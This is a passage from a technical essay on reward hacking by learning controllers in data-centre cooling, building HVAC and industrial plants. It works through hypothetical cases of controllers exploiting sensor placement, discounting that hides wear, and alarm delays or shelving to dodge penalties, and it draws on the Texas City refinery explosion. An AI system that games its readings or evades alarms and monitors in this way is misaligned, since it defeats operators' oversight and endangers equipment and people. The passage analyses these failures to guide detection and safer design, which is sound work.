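A reward based on total power avoids this flaw, because it counts a kilowatt used by a server fan the same as one used by a chiller. Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization*, used such a reward to train a controller for a simulated data centre with two server rooms. The controller set a temperature and an airflow for each room. Across weather records from five US locations, average power, including the servers, was 98.3 kW, 22% less than the 126.2 kW used under the simulator's built-in controller.

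Hagström, Garg and Oliveira (2024), in *Employing Federated Learning for Training Autonomous HVAC Systems*, used the same simulated building and a similar reward:

R = r_west + r_east − λ (P_IT + P_HVAC)

P_IT is the power of the computing equipment, P_HVAC is the power of the cooling system, and λ is a penalty of 0.01 points per kilowatt. Each room's temperature score, r, is close to 1 at the target of 22.5°C, falls towards zero on either side, and becomes negative outside 18 to 27°C.

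Under this formula, the hypothetical change that raised total power by 30 kW would lower the reward by 0.3 points, whereas a reward equal to the negative of PUE would rise by 0.03. If the controller let both rooms warm from 22.5 to 27°C, the temperature scores would lower the reward by almost 2 points, about as much as an extra 200 kW would. The simulated site draws only around 100 kW in total, so no energy saving could make up for that loss.

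Neither study used a PUE reward, so their results do not show how easily a learning controller would find the server-fan effect. Total power also has to come from a meter or simulator that includes the fans. If a simulator kept server power constant as the air warmed, the training reward would reflect the saving on cooling but not the extra fan power.

*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for learning controllers in liquid-cooled data centres, explains one action as a different compromise. The controller runs the cooling tower at its lowest setting to save energy, and some server cabinets miss their temperature targets. The sensors record the shortfall, so the result depends on how the designers weighted energy against temperature, as in the hotels.

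### Hot spots between rack sensors

A reward based on total power does not reveal a hot server that no sensor measures. According to *Runtime data center temperature prediction using Grammatical Evolution techniques* (2022), servers in one room receive air at different temperatures depending on the temperature of the air from the cooling units, how much of it the perforated floor tiles let through, and how much hot exhaust mixes in from neighbouring servers. Most servers shut down at a critical temperature to protect themselves, so an average temperature for the room is not enough.

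A simple mixing formula shows how a controller could create a hot spot:

T_inlet = (1 − φ) · T_supply + φ · T_exhaust

Here φ is the share of a server's intake air that is recirculated exhaust. In a hypothetical room, the supply air is at 22°C and the exhaust is at 37°C. The only sensor is halfway up a rack in the middle of a row, where φ is 5%, so it reads 22.75°C. At the top of the end rack, φ is 30% and the air enters the servers at 26.5°C, just within a limit of 27°C.

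The controller now reduces the supply airflow by 20%. The servers draw in as much air as before, so more of it comes from the hot side. If the sensor's position is well supplied, its φ stays at 5% and its reading does not change. At the top of the end rack, φ rises to 50% and the inlet temperature reaches 29.5°C. The power of the supply fans falls by about half, because it varies roughly with the cube of the airflow.

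A controller that learned to keep the airflow low in this way would exploit the sensor's position. The overheated servers would speed up their fans, and a PUE reward would count that extra power as computing. A total-power reward would penalise the extra power, but slowing the supply fans could easily save more than the server fans added.

The two simulated controllers could not have learned to avoid hot spots, because none can form in their simulator. Each room covers more than 230 m² but has a single average air temperature, so every rack receives the same air. Moriyama and colleagues' controller can cut airflow to a quarter of its maximum, and the simulator registers harm only if the average temperature changes. The team planned to use the controller in one of IBM's own data centres, where low airflow could overheat individual racks.

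A controller can allow for hot spots by adding a safety margin to the measured temperature. *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) proposes this for a controller that plans by optimisation instead of learning by trial and error. The controller finds the zones that contain the hottest servers and adds a margin to each zone's temperature. The margin is based on past differences between server and zone temperatures, for example their 95th percentile.

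Such a margin is reliable only under the operating conditions that produced it. In the invented room, past data would suggest a margin of 3.75°C, the difference between the end rack and the sensor before the airflow changed. After the change, the estimate of the end rack's temperature would still be 26.5°C, three degrees too low. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is based on the same weakness. The proposed controller already collects temperatures from individual servers, though, so an operator could check the estimate against them.

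Physical changes also help. Clement and colleagues recommend barriers between the cold air in front of the servers and the hot air behind them. Less exhaust then leaks back, so φ is smaller everywhere and readings from a few sensors represent the room better.

### Google's systems of 2016 and 2018

The best-known use of machine learning to cool working data centres is Google's. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes two versions. The 2016 system recommended settings, and human operators decided whether to apply them. The operators learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much work. The 2018 system applied its settings directly.

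The newer system worked much as BCOOLER later did. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the results of possible settings, and chose the settings predicted to use the least energy within the safety limits.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The system rejected settings if it had little confidence in its predictions for them. It checked its choice against the operators' limits, and the data centre's local controls checked the choice again against their own. The other mechanisms were continuous monitoring, constant communication between the cloud and the plant, automatic withdrawal to a neutral state after a violation, smooth handovers, fixed rules as a backup, and an override for the operators. Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

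These precautions guard against many failures, but the automatic ones would not respond to a hot spot that no sensor measured. Such a hot spot is less likely with thousands of sensors than in the invented room. Gamble and Gao do not say where the sensors were, so their account does not show how well the sensors covered the racks.

The reported energy saving was 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later. Google measured the saving against performance before AI control, instead of alternating controllers day by day as Luo and colleagues later did in commercial buildings. Changes in weather, equipment or computing load could therefore explain part of the improvement.

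Google measured this saving in kilowatts per ton rather than by PUE. Kilowatts per ton is the power needed for each ton of cooling, where a ton is a rate of heat removal equal to about 3.5 kW. Like PUE, this measure can improve when server fans use more electricity, because that electricity becomes heat that the cooling system must remove. If all the overhead in the invented data centre were cooling, the figure would improve from 0.88 to 0.77 kW per ton, or about 12%, while the site used 2.4% more electricity. A 30% improvement in kilowatts per ton therefore does not show how much the site's total consumption changed.

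There is no sign that Google's savings came from making server fans work harder. The only new behaviour Gamble and Gao describe in detail suggests otherwise. In winter, the system used the cold weather to produce colder water than usual, which an operator said reduced the energy needed for cooling. Gamble and Gao do not say whether the energy the system minimised included the servers' own consumption.

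It is also unclear whether Google's data-centre cooling used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it as a confirmed case because that would require a public primary source showing that the controller used RL rather than predictive control. Yet the survey also describes Luo and colleagues' work as building on earlier reinforcement learning for Google's data centres.

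Whether such a system counts as reinforcement learning makes little difference to the risk. A system that predicts readings and then searches for the settings with the best prediction can exploit a gap between readings and true conditions if its training data include the results of exploiting that gap. Google's training set grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million in under a year, and the system was controlling equipment for at least part of that time.

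Meta has also published work on cooling data centres with reinforcement learning trained in a simulator, cited in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). Neither Google's account nor the simulation studies document a controller that improved its PUE by overworking server fans or kept rack sensors cool while servers between them overheated. The lack of such reports is weak evidence that Google's system is safe, because Gamble and Gao publish no fan speeds and no temperatures for individual servers.

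Data centres are nonetheless better placed than most buildings to detect when a controller is optimising readings instead of true conditions. Clement and colleagues recorded fan speeds and internal processor temperatures on every server they tested. An operator who kept such measurements out of the controller's reward could compare them on days with similar computing loads. Faster fans alongside a better PUE would suggest the accounting flaw. A few unusually hot processors under normal rack readings would suggest a hot spot.

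## Wear that appears after the controller's horizon

A data-centre operator can check fan speeds and processor temperatures the same day a controller changes the cooling, but machine wear takes longer to appear. Luo and colleagues note that chillers lose capacity and efficiency over months to years, as minerals, biofilm, dirt and corrosion build up on their heat-exchange surfaces.

When a controller fails to account for wear, it is often because no sensor measures it. A plant may log a compressor's power every five minutes but have no instrument for the condition of its bearings, so the controller's objective counts only the electricity used by a start that strains them. In other cases, the damage is eventually recorded as higher power use or a repair bill, but so long after the action that the controller gives it almost no weight.

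### How discounting removes a late cost

A controller with discount factor γ multiplies a penalty that arrives n steps later by γⁿ. In Ali and colleagues' hotel controller, γ is 0.98 and a day has 288 five-minute steps, so a penalty that arrives a day later is multiplied by 0.98²⁸⁸, or about 0.003. Luo and colleagues' BCOOLER instead weights every minute of its 15-minute prediction equally and gives no weight to anything later.

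| Delay before the cost appears | Weight in the hotel controller | Weight in BCOOLER's energy prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 96% | Full |
| 1 hour | 78% | None |
| 1 day | 0.3% | None |
| 1 week | Practically zero (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) | None |

Suppose switching a machine off and on again saves energy worth 1 point now but causes damage that appears a day later and carries a penalty of 100 points. With the hotel's discount factor, the penalty counts for 0.3 points, so the controller switches the machine off and on. If the damage appeared after a week, the penalty would have to be about half a billion billion points to change the decision.

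BCOOLER's daily retraining does not solve this problem. If a month of frequent starts made a chiller less efficient, the networks would learn that the plant now uses more power, but not that the starts caused the increase, because nothing in their training links the two.

Raising the discount factor, γ, helps only up to a point. To give half weight to a cost that arrives a week later, γ would have to be about 0.99966, and the controller would have to estimate the combined effect of thousands of steps from noisy data. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) discusses maximising the average reward per step, which avoids discounting, but describes this approach as largely unexplored. Neither approach helps if the damage never appears in the data.

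### The Industrial Benchmark

*A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* (Hein, Depeweg and colleagues, 2017) presents the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated machine in which saving energy increases wear. Its developers built it largely at Siemens and drew on experience with gas and wind turbines, but they did not design it to approximate any real system.

The controller adjusts three settings, called velocity (v), gain (g) and shift (h), each between 0 and 100. It also observes the machine's consumption (c), its fatigue (f) and a "setpoint" (p). This setpoint is not a target for the controller to hold. It stands for an outside force, such as the load on a power plant or the wind speed at a turbine, as *Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Controllers using Particle Swarm Optimization and Genetic Programming* (2018) explains. It can stay constant or change over time, and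 the controller cannot influence it. The reward at each step is

r = −c − 3f

Most of the consumption comes from an operating cost:

θ = exp[(2p + 4v + 2.5g) / 100]

This cost reaches the consumption reading only five to nine steps later, most strongly after seven, and with added noise. Fatigue starts from a basic level,

f_b = max(0, 30,000 / (5v + 100) − 0.01g²)

and the machine's condition then scales it: f = f_b (1 + 2α) / 3, where the amplification α lies between 0 and 1. Lowering velocity or gain therefore reduces the operating cost but generally raises fatigue.

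The table applies these formulas to a machine with a setpoint of 70 and a velocity of 50, ignoring noise and the effect of shift.

| | Gain of 50 | Gain of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | 105 | 30 |
| Basic fatigue | 61 | 86 |
| Total penalty with no amplification (α = 0) | 165 | 116 |
| Total penalty with high amplification (α ≈ 0.92) | 277 | 273 |

The lower gain is clearly better with no amplification, but it loses almost all of its advantage when amplification is high. The amplification also depends on how the controller has run the machine. Two hidden variables build up over time, and once either passes 1.2, it normally grows by a tenth at each step, up to a ceiling of 5, while fatigue jumps to a higher level. Lower gain makes this runaway growth more likely, so comparing settings at equal amplification makes the lower, energy-saving gain look better than it is.

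In a demonstration with random actions, one hidden variable began runaway growth at around step 80, and fatigue shifted to the higher level at around step 100. A controller that looked only a few steps ahead would miss this build-up. It would also miss the extra consumption caused by a higher velocity or gain, which takes at least five steps to appear, whereas basic fatigue responds at once. A short horizon can therefore lead a controller to neglect energy use as well as wear, depending on which effect appears later.

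The benchmark's delays are still short compared with those in a real plant. A discount factor of 0.98 keeps 87% of a penalty's weight after seven steps and 67% after twenty. The benchmark also makes fatigue observable and includes it in the reward, so it mainly tests how a controller balances measured wear against energy.

### How learned policies trade energy for fatigue

Weber, Swazinna and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Control Policies for Variable Objectives from Offline Data*, trained a single policy whose fatigue weight an operator can change while it runs. They used recorded data from random actions and kept the setpoint at 70. When they raised the weight, the policy reduced fatigue more steeply and used more energy. At the standard weight of 3, its average return was −195, about as good as that of policies trained only for that weight.

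Weber and colleagues also addressed a kind of wear that the original reward omits. In the benchmark, a policy gets the lowest consumption penalty by continually moving the shift setting up and down in a smooth cycle, and there is no penalty for the movement. They added one based on how much shift had varied over the previous ten steps. With a larger penalty, the policy made smaller swings, and they report no loss on the other performance measure.

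Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the standard reward flawed because it encourages inaction. The 2017 equations do not support this if inaction means running the machine as low as possible, since basic fatigue is 300 when velocity and gain are zero, about five times its level when both are 50. Gu and colleagues changed the task by treating the setpoint as a target for velocity and giving consumption and fatigue a weight of only 0.005 each. A fatigue level of 67 then lowers the reward about as much as missing the velocity target by 6.

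Gu and colleagues' best policies reduced gain to its minimum, a setting they call "eco-mode" and describe as minimising both consumption and fatigue. Under the 2017 equations, cutting gain from 50 to 0 at a velocity of 70 lowers the operating cost from 233 to 67 but raises basic fatigue from 42 to 67. This trade would also be worthwhile under the original weights, at equal amplification. But they report only the combined reward, so their results do not show how much fatigue rose in exchange for the energy saving.

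Training was also unreliable. Across 50 attempts, two of the three algorithms sometimes solved the task and sometimes got stuck in a poor solution. The team therefore fixed gain and shift at the values the best policy had found and let an ordinary feedback loop control velocity. The total reward over 200 steps was −203, compared with −292 for a feedback loop that left gain and shift alone. Fixing these values makes the controller more predictable, but it also carries any mistake in the fatigue weight into a controller that no longer learns.

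Some uses of the benchmark remove the delays. *Variational Quantum Circuits in Offline Contextual Bandit Problems* (2025) keeps the threefold weight on fatigue but averages the reward over 100 steps after the machine has settled. The model learns to predict this average for each choice of settings, so a good result is little evidence of how a controller would handle damage that builds up later.

### Limits on switching in chillers and hotel valves

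BCOOLER's designers left the decision to switch off a chiller to handwritten rules instead of its neural networks. Because of the two-hour limit on cycling, switching one off was safe only if the others could be predicted to provide enough cooling for that long, and the networks' horizon was only 15 minutes.

During the trials, BCOOLER was also given no control over the order in which the chillers turn on and off. Operators can change this order only every few weeks, and they must balance the chillers' running hours over a similar period. A controller with a 15-minute horizon could keep choosing the most efficient chiller without accounting for the fact that this chiller was accumulating most of the hours. The trials provide no evidence on whether BCOOLER would have done so.

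The hotel policy sends the fan-coil units on-off commands, which Ali and colleagues call "bang-bang". These could wear a valve and its motor by repeatedly driving the valve through its full stroke, but the policy runs in shadow mode, so its commands have not moved any valves. It is also more likely that the policy sends these commands because it was not trained on some of the units than because it learned to accept valve wear.

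Two fixed safeguards, independent of what the policy has learned, would limit how fast and how often commands change on real equipment. One limits changes to 10 percentage points per five-minute step, so a full stroke takes at least 50 minutes. The other makes the controller hold a position for three steps and ignore changes smaller than 2 points.

### Start-stop wear in a factory heating network

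Lademann and colleagues provide evidence from a real heat supply system under learned control at the ETA Research Factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt. The system includes a boiler, heat storage and two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to produce heat and electricity. Frequent starts wear these units, and the manufacturer specifies an average run of at least three hours.

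The team trained an RL controller in simulation and then ran it on the real network for three days. Its reward included energy and maintenance costs and a penalty for switching equipment on. A separate rule prevented the controller from shutting down a combined heat and power unit within three hours of its start.

| | Fixed rules, simulated 90 days | RL, simulated 90 days | Fixed rules, real 3 days | RL, real 3 days |
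|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average run time | 15.6 h | 4.4 h | 11.2 h | 10.8 h |
| Operating cost per kWh | 8.8 ct | 7.2 ct | 8.3 ct | 8.6 ct |
| Shortfall from target temperature | 1.1°C | 0.9°C | 1.1°C | 3.5°C |

In simulation, the RL controller cut operating costs by 18% but shortened the average length of a run by more than 70%. For the same number of running hours, that means about three and a half times as many starts. The average stayed above the manufacturer's minimum, but the controller used up most of the margin that the fixed rules had left, much as BCOOLER raised the water temperature to its 45°F limit.

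The real trial did not reproduce this difference. Average run times were almost equal, but a unit can complete only six or seven runs of 10.8 hours in three days, so the comparison includes very few starts. The RL controller also lost its cost advantage and kept the water further below the target temperature.

In both settings, the controller left the second combined heat and power unit off and frequently switched the heat storage between charging and discharging. The wear measure covers only the units' run times, so it would not capture any wear on the storage system's valves and pumps, or the uneven use of the two units. Lademann and colleagues report no damage to the storage system and credit its constant use with making the network more stable. Other researchers can examine the switching in the scenario data and results, published as Lademann, Clement and colleagues (2026), *Supplementary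 Material*.

The team also suspects that its discount factor gave too little weight to future rewards, which may help explain why the controller did not take advantage of changing electricity prices. The effect of a discount factor also depends on the length of the time step. The team's controller acted every three minutes, and at that interval a factor of 0.98 would give a cost one day ahead 0.006% of its full weight, compared with 0.3% at five-minute steps.

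### Penalties, minimum run times and wear models

A switching penalty applies as soon as a start happens, so discounting cannot shrink it before it affects the decision. The right amount is hard to choose. If a start does €5 of damage and saves €3 of energy, a €5 penalty prevents it but a €2 penalty does not. Lademann and colleagues point out that wear has no direct price in their system, so they used the behaviour of the fixed rules as a reference when setting the weights. Even so, the average run in simulation fell to 4.4 hours. The penalty may have been too low, or the saving may have justified the extra starts, but the team had no measurement of damage to check this.

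How the penalty measures movement also matters. Ali and colleagues penalise the distance a valve moves, while Weber and colleagues penalise the spread of its recent positions. In a constructed example, one policy moves a setting steadily from 1 to 10 over ten readings, and another alternates between 49.5 and 50.5. Both cover a distance of 9 units. Weber and colleagues' formula gives the steady movement a penalty of 82.5 and the alternation only 2.5, although the alternation reverses direction at almost every reading. If reversals caused most of the wear, a controller could earn more reward by alternating rapidly. A penalty on distance would also be wrong for such a machine, because it would treat the two policies alike.

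Minimum run times are harder for a controller to trade for energy savings, because it cannot end a run early if the equipment rejects the command. But the limit prevents only the fastest cycling. A rule of one cycle every two hours still permits twelve a day, or more than 4,000 a year. A minimum run time can also keep a machine running when nobody needs its output, so operators have a reason to keep the minimum short.

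A wear model is more flexible. It estimates the damage D that an action will eventually cause and subtracts it immediately:

r = −E − λD

where E is the energy cost and λ converts damage into the same units. Fatigue in the Industrial Benchmark plays this role, and Weber and colleagues' results show in simulation that a policy responds when the weight on it rises. In the benchmark, though, the fatigue number is the true condition by definition. A model for a real compressor would have to estimate damage from readings such as temperature, current and the number of starts. The estimate is then a proxy, and a controller can learn to favour actions that the model wrongly treats as harmless. Engineers would need inspections of worn parts to correct the model, and those might come only once a year.

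### Why alternating-day trials cannot attribute slow damage

In their alternating-day trials, Luo and colleagues dropped the first two hours of data after each handover. This removed short-lived effects, such as water that the previous controller had left unusually cold. It could not remove the effects of wear, because both controllers used the same machine and any damage done by one carried over to the other's days.

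In a hypothetical trial, a learned controller and a set of fixed rules run a chiller on alternate days. The learned controller starts the chiller ten times a day, and the fixed rules start it twice. After 90 days the chiller has started 540 times, 450 of them under the learned controller. If the wear from these starts makes the chiller use 3% more power, the increase affects both controllers' days equally, so a learned controller that used 9% less energy at the beginning still appears to use 9% less at the end. The learned controller caused five-sixths of the wear, but half of the days affected by it count against the fixed rules. If the compressor then fails, the date of the failure gives almost no indication of which controller was responsible.

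Sorting the results by weather and cooling load does not help, because the worn chiller is in every category. Longer trials would reveal more damage but still mix the two controllers' contributions to it. The hotel pilot will have the same limitation. Ali and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10% energy saving would take about four weeks, and a 5% saving about four months. Both periods are short compared with the months to years over which Luo and colleagues' chillers degraded.

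Operators can still tell which controller used the equipment harder by counting starts, running hours and valve movements separately for each controller's days. Estimating damage from those counts requires a wear model. To compare damage directly, a trial must give each controller its own machines throughout. Kazmi and colleagues' hot-water study had a suitable design, because it randomly assigned whole houses to either the learned controller or the fixed rule. A similar trial that ran for several years could compare repairs and worn parts between the two groups.

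## Alarms that depend on the same sensors as the controller

Wear can go unnoticed until the next inspection, but rising pressure or an overfilling vessel may need a response within minutes, so plants rely on alarms. If an alarm uses the same sensor as the controller, one wrong reading can make both respond wrongly. And if the reward penalises alarms, the controller can learn to keep the alarm from sounding without making the plant any safer.

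### How a process alarm works

InTech's *Applying Alarm Management* (2019) describes a basic alarm as a trigger value combined with a delay, a deadband or both:

- The threshold is the reading that triggers the alarm, such as 80°C.
- The deadband is how far the reading must fall back before the alarm clears. With a deadband of 2°C, an alarm that starts at 80°C clears at 78°C.
- The on-delay is how long the reading must stay past the threshold before the alarm starts. An off-delay similarly postpones the clearing of the alarm.

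*Alarm Management*, by the control-system maker Emerson, explains that the deadband stops an alarm from chattering, or switching on and off as a reading hovers around the threshold. Operators can also shelve an alarm, which means suppressing it temporarily. *Suppressing Plant Alarms*, a post by Emerson, recommends considering a longer on-delay for any alarm that sounds more than six times an hour.

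A longer alarm delay means fewer nuisance alarms but less time to act. The standards body IEC (2022) distinguishes the alarm threshold from the consequence threshold, where harm begins, and from the time allowed for a response. Suppose a vessel has an alarm set at 80°C and is damaged at 95°C, and a failed pump causes it to warm by 1°C a minute. An immediate alarm would give the operator 15 minutes to act, but a ten-minute delay leaves only five.

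### Avoiding the alarm instead of the hazard

A controller penalised for alarms can avoid the penalty by holding the reading just under the threshold. If the sensor is correct, the vessel is within its limit but has little safety margin. At 79.5°C, the vessel in the example would reach the threshold half a minute after the pump failed, compared with ten minutes from 70°C. If the sensor reads 3°C low, a reading of 79.5°C means the vessel is already at 82.5°C, and the alarm has not sounded.

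The alarm's ten-minute delay gives the controller another way to avoid triggering it. Suppose the timer restarts whenever the reading drops below 80°C, and the controller can change the temperature quickly. If it repeatedly runs the vessel at 84°C for eight minutes and then cools it to 79°C for two, the timer never runs out, although the vessel averages 83°C and spends 48 minutes of every hour above the threshold.

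Whether the controller learns to do this depends on the reward. In the next table, each minute above the threshold earns 1 point from extra production. One version of the reward deducts 100 points each time an alarm starts, and the other deducts 5 points for each minute an alarm is on.

| Behaviour over 24 hours | Minutes above threshold | Alarms | Reward with penalty per alarm | Reward with penalty per minute of alarm |
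|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always below | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight minutes above, two below | 1,152 | 0 | 1,152 | 1,152 |
| Always above | 1,440 | 1 | 1,340 | −5,710 |

A penalty per alarm favours staying above the threshold all day, because an alarm that never clears is penalised only once. A penalty per minute of alarm discourages that but does not affect the eight-minute excursions. Deducting 5 points for every minute above the threshold would outweigh what the controller gains from those excursions, but it would also penalise the brief spikes that the delay was meant to ignore, and it would still depend on the sensor.

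The excursions are harmful only if damage can build up across them. If the vessel could tolerate 84°C for less than ten minutes at a time, with two minutes to recover in between, the controller would have found a legitimate way to increase production.

Shelving alarms could also weaken the penalty. If the reward function penalises only alarms that operators have not shelved, a controller that repeatedly sets off the same alarm may stop being penalised once someone suppresses it. This is harder to learn than a fixed delay because it depends on how people respond.

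These examples are hypothetical. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Ali and colleagues report a controller that learned to avoid an alarm in this way, and the collection of specification-gaming cases has no entries from industrial plants. Engineers could test for the behaviour safely by adding delayed alarms, and a penalty for setting them off, to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant often used to compare controllers.

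### The Texas City refinery explosion

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated it, published its findings in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The case is a precedent for misleading readings, but no learning controller was exploiting them, because operators were restarting a unit through a conventional computerised control system.

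The accident began in a 170-foot (52 m) tower that separated light hydrocarbons from heavier ones. Its level sensor covered only a 5-foot span within the bottom 9 feet. After the accident, investigators calculated how much liquid the tower had really held:

| Time | Level shown | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| End of filling on the night shift | 8.95 ft (2.7 m) | 13.3 ft (4 m) |
| 11:16 am | 8.65 ft (2.6 m) | 67 ft (20 m) |
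| 11:50 am | 8.4 ft (2.6 m) | 98 ft (30 m) |
| 12:42 pm | 8 ft (2.4 m) | 140 ft (43 m) |
| 1:04 pm | 7.9 ft (2.4 m) | 158 ft (48 m) |

Ten minutes after the last of these readings, liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower and forced open three relief valves. About 51,900 gallons (196,500 litres) flowed towards a drum whose vent stack opened to the air. Flammable liquid poured from the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded at about 1:20 pm.

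The level sensor was calibrated incorrectly for the density of the liquid at its operating temperature. This type of sensor works by buoyancy, so once liquid covers it, further filling cannot raise the reading. Heating can still lower the reading by making the liquid less dense, which probably explains why the reading fell as the tower filled.

The tower had two high-level alarms. The first was set to sound when the level sensor read 7.6 feet. It went off at 3:09 am and stayed on until the explosion, but operators routinely filled the tower past that point during startups, so the alarm didn't alert them to anything unusual. The second used a separate, hardwired switch that should have responded at 7.9 feet, but it never sounded because worn and misaligned parts had jammed the switch.

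When the second alarm didn't sound, the operator at the controls took this as confirmation that the level had dropped. He expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up, so the false reading also looked plausible. Nobody could check the level by eye, because the tower's sight glass had been too dirty to read for years.

Other readings could have exposed the error. At 10:10 am, the control system showed about 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow figure was wrong, and probably no liquid was leaving. But even if both figures had been correct and stayed constant until 12:59 pm, when liquid did begin to leave, the tower would have gained enough liquid to fill about 86 feet of its height. The two flows appeared on different screens, and the system did not calculate the difference.

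The false reading was one of many causes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation". Staff had reported the faulty level sensor before the startup, but supervisors postponed the repair. A supervisor also stopped the alarm checks because there was no time to finish them. The operator at the controls had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. All the deaths occurred in or around work trailers placed too close to the unit.

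Other refineries have had similar failures. In 1994, operators at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, pumped liquid into a tower for several hours with its outlet shut, misled by wrong readings of the level, the outflow and the valve position. In December 2005, a newly installed level sensor failed at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, and a tower overfilled. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites a review in which Henry Kister, a specialist in such towers, identified faulty level measurement and control as the main causes of high liquid levels.

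A learning controller could have had an incentive to make the same mistake. The startup procedure called for a level reading of 50%. If a controller had earned more reward the closer the reading was to 50%, its reward would have risen as the reading fell from 97% to 78%, even as the tower filled almost to the top. It could have lowered the reading further by heating the liquid. The accident does not show that a controller would have learned to do this.

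### When BCOOLER lost control

The fixed rules took over when BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, or when a software fault or conflicting limits kept it from producing any settings. Trane then had to flip a switch by hand before BCOOLER could resume.

The rule catches failures that appear in the readings. If BCOOLER's networks underestimated how warm the water would get, the reading would pass the limit and the plant would remove BCOOLER from control. The rule also exposed some faults in the data. Luo and colleagues write that automatic checks caught many such faults, but the team found others only through close monitoring or after the plant had removed BCOOLER from control.

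However, each limit on a future reading applied to one specific sensor, so a sensor stuck at an acceptable value would never trigger removal. A sensor that reads low delays it. If L is the limit, τ the tolerance and b the sensor's error, removal happens only when the true temperature exceeds

L + τ − b

Luo and colleagues do not give the size of the tolerance. If it were 1°F, with a limit of 45°F and a master sensor that reads 2°F low, the water could reach 48°F (8.9°C) before the rule took control away from BCOOLER. When BCOOLER used its 47°F setpoint, the master sensor read 45°F, so the rule's condition was not met, whether or not the water was too warm.

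Removal also does not repair the sensor. Any fixed rule that relies on the same reading will go on making the same error.

### A 60% violation rate in the hotel

The hotel controller can take over a unit after at least five hours in shadow mode if its predicted violation rate is below 0.40, or if an operator approves it. The system is designed to return the controller to shadow mode if its measured violation rate reaches 0.60. Ali and colleagues do not define a violation for this purpose or give the period over which the system calculates the rate.

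If the system calculates the rate over an hour, a room can be outside its limits for 35 minutes of every hour, or seven of the twelve control steps, without triggering demotion. If it calculates the rate over a whole day, the room can be too warm for 14 hours of it. Five hours in shadow mode could also fall entirely at night, so the controller would not be tested in the afternoon heat.

The hotel's existing control may not do much better than the threshold of 0.60, even though that threshold looks lenient. In the one-unit simulation, the hotel's historical commands produced violations 57.4% of the time. If the promotion rule counts violations in the same way, the learned policy's violation rate of 42.3% would have been slightly too high for promotion.

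If the thermometer is correct, the demotion rule should catch a controller that keeps a valve shut, because the room would soon be too warm at nearly every step. But a rate measures how often the temperature is wrong, not by how much, so a room 8°C too warm counts the same as one barely over the limit. The rule would also miss a controller that cooled the thermostat and left the bed warm. The rule remains untested in live control.

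The next table compares the two rules, assuming that BCOOLER's tolerance depends on the size of a breach and not its duration.

| Failure | BCOOLER's rule | Hotel rule |
|---|---|---|
| Readings far outside the limits for hours | Removal | Demotion once the rate reaches 0.60 |
| One large excursion lasting a few minutes | Removal | Probably no demotion |
| Constant small breach | No removal if within the tolerance | Demotion if small breaches count |
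| Normal readings but a bad true condition | No removal | No demotion |
| Good true condition but readings far outside the limits | Unnecessary removal | Unnecessary demotion |

### A separately sensed safety system

Engineers usually address this with a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors and logic and can shut equipment down without waiting for an operator. ISA, a professional society for automation engineers, leaves the design of these systems out of its alarm standard and refers readers to a separate one.

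The tower at Texas City had no automatic shutdown for a high level. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommends independent safety systems for towers where overfilling could have severe consequences. Such a system could cut off the feed or the heating when the level rose too high. The agency also cites an industry ranking that rates operating procedures as less reliable than automatic shutdowns, because procedures depend on people acting correctly and in time. Alarms have the same weakness, since someone must respond to them.

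For a learning controller, the safety sensor has to be kept out of the reward as well as wired separately. If its reading is part of the reward, the controller can learn to keep that reading low, as it would with any other. Leaving it out reduces this incentive but does not remove it completely, because a shutdown stops production. A controller that has experienced several shutdowns may learn which actions lead to them and operate just short of that point. If the safety sensor is badly placed, the controller could then also learn to exploit the difference between the sensor's reading and the true conditions.

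Separate instruments can also fail together. Texas City's second alarm did not depend on the level sensor, but the same poor maintenance affected both, as well as the high-level alarm on the drum that received the overflow. Technicians often tested the drum's alarm by pushing its float with a rod, which hid the damage that probably kept it silent during the accident. Instruments can also share a wrong assumption. Two buoyancy sensors calibrated for the same incorrect density would agree and both be wrong. Measuring the pressure at the bottom of the tower would provide a different kind of evidence, and comparing it with the level readings is one way to find a faulty sensor.

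Unnecessary shutdowns are risky because each one leads to a restart. Amoco, which owned the Texas City refinery before BP, analysed 15 years of its operations and found that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than during normal operation. Engineers therefore have a reason not to set a shutdown threshold too close to normal operating conditions, which leaves a range where a controller can do harm without triggering a shutdown.

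In buildings, that range includes most of the failures in the earlier cases. A shutdown system could protect a chiller from freezing or a boiler from overheating, but it would not respond to a bedroom 2°C too warm or chilled water 2°F over its limit, because neither is dangerous enough to justify switching off the plant.

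## Sensor checks and independent measurements

Operators need other ways to find errors too small to trigger a safety shutdown. Such errors are common. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (Xu, Fu and colleagues) cites a study in which sensor bias and drift made up more than a quarter of the faults in variable-air-volume units, which control how much cool air each zone receives.

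### Range and stuck-value tests

The simplest checks look at one sensor at a time. A range test rejects physically implausible readings, such as chilled water at −40°C. A stuck-value test flags a reading that has stayed exactly the same for suspiciously long.

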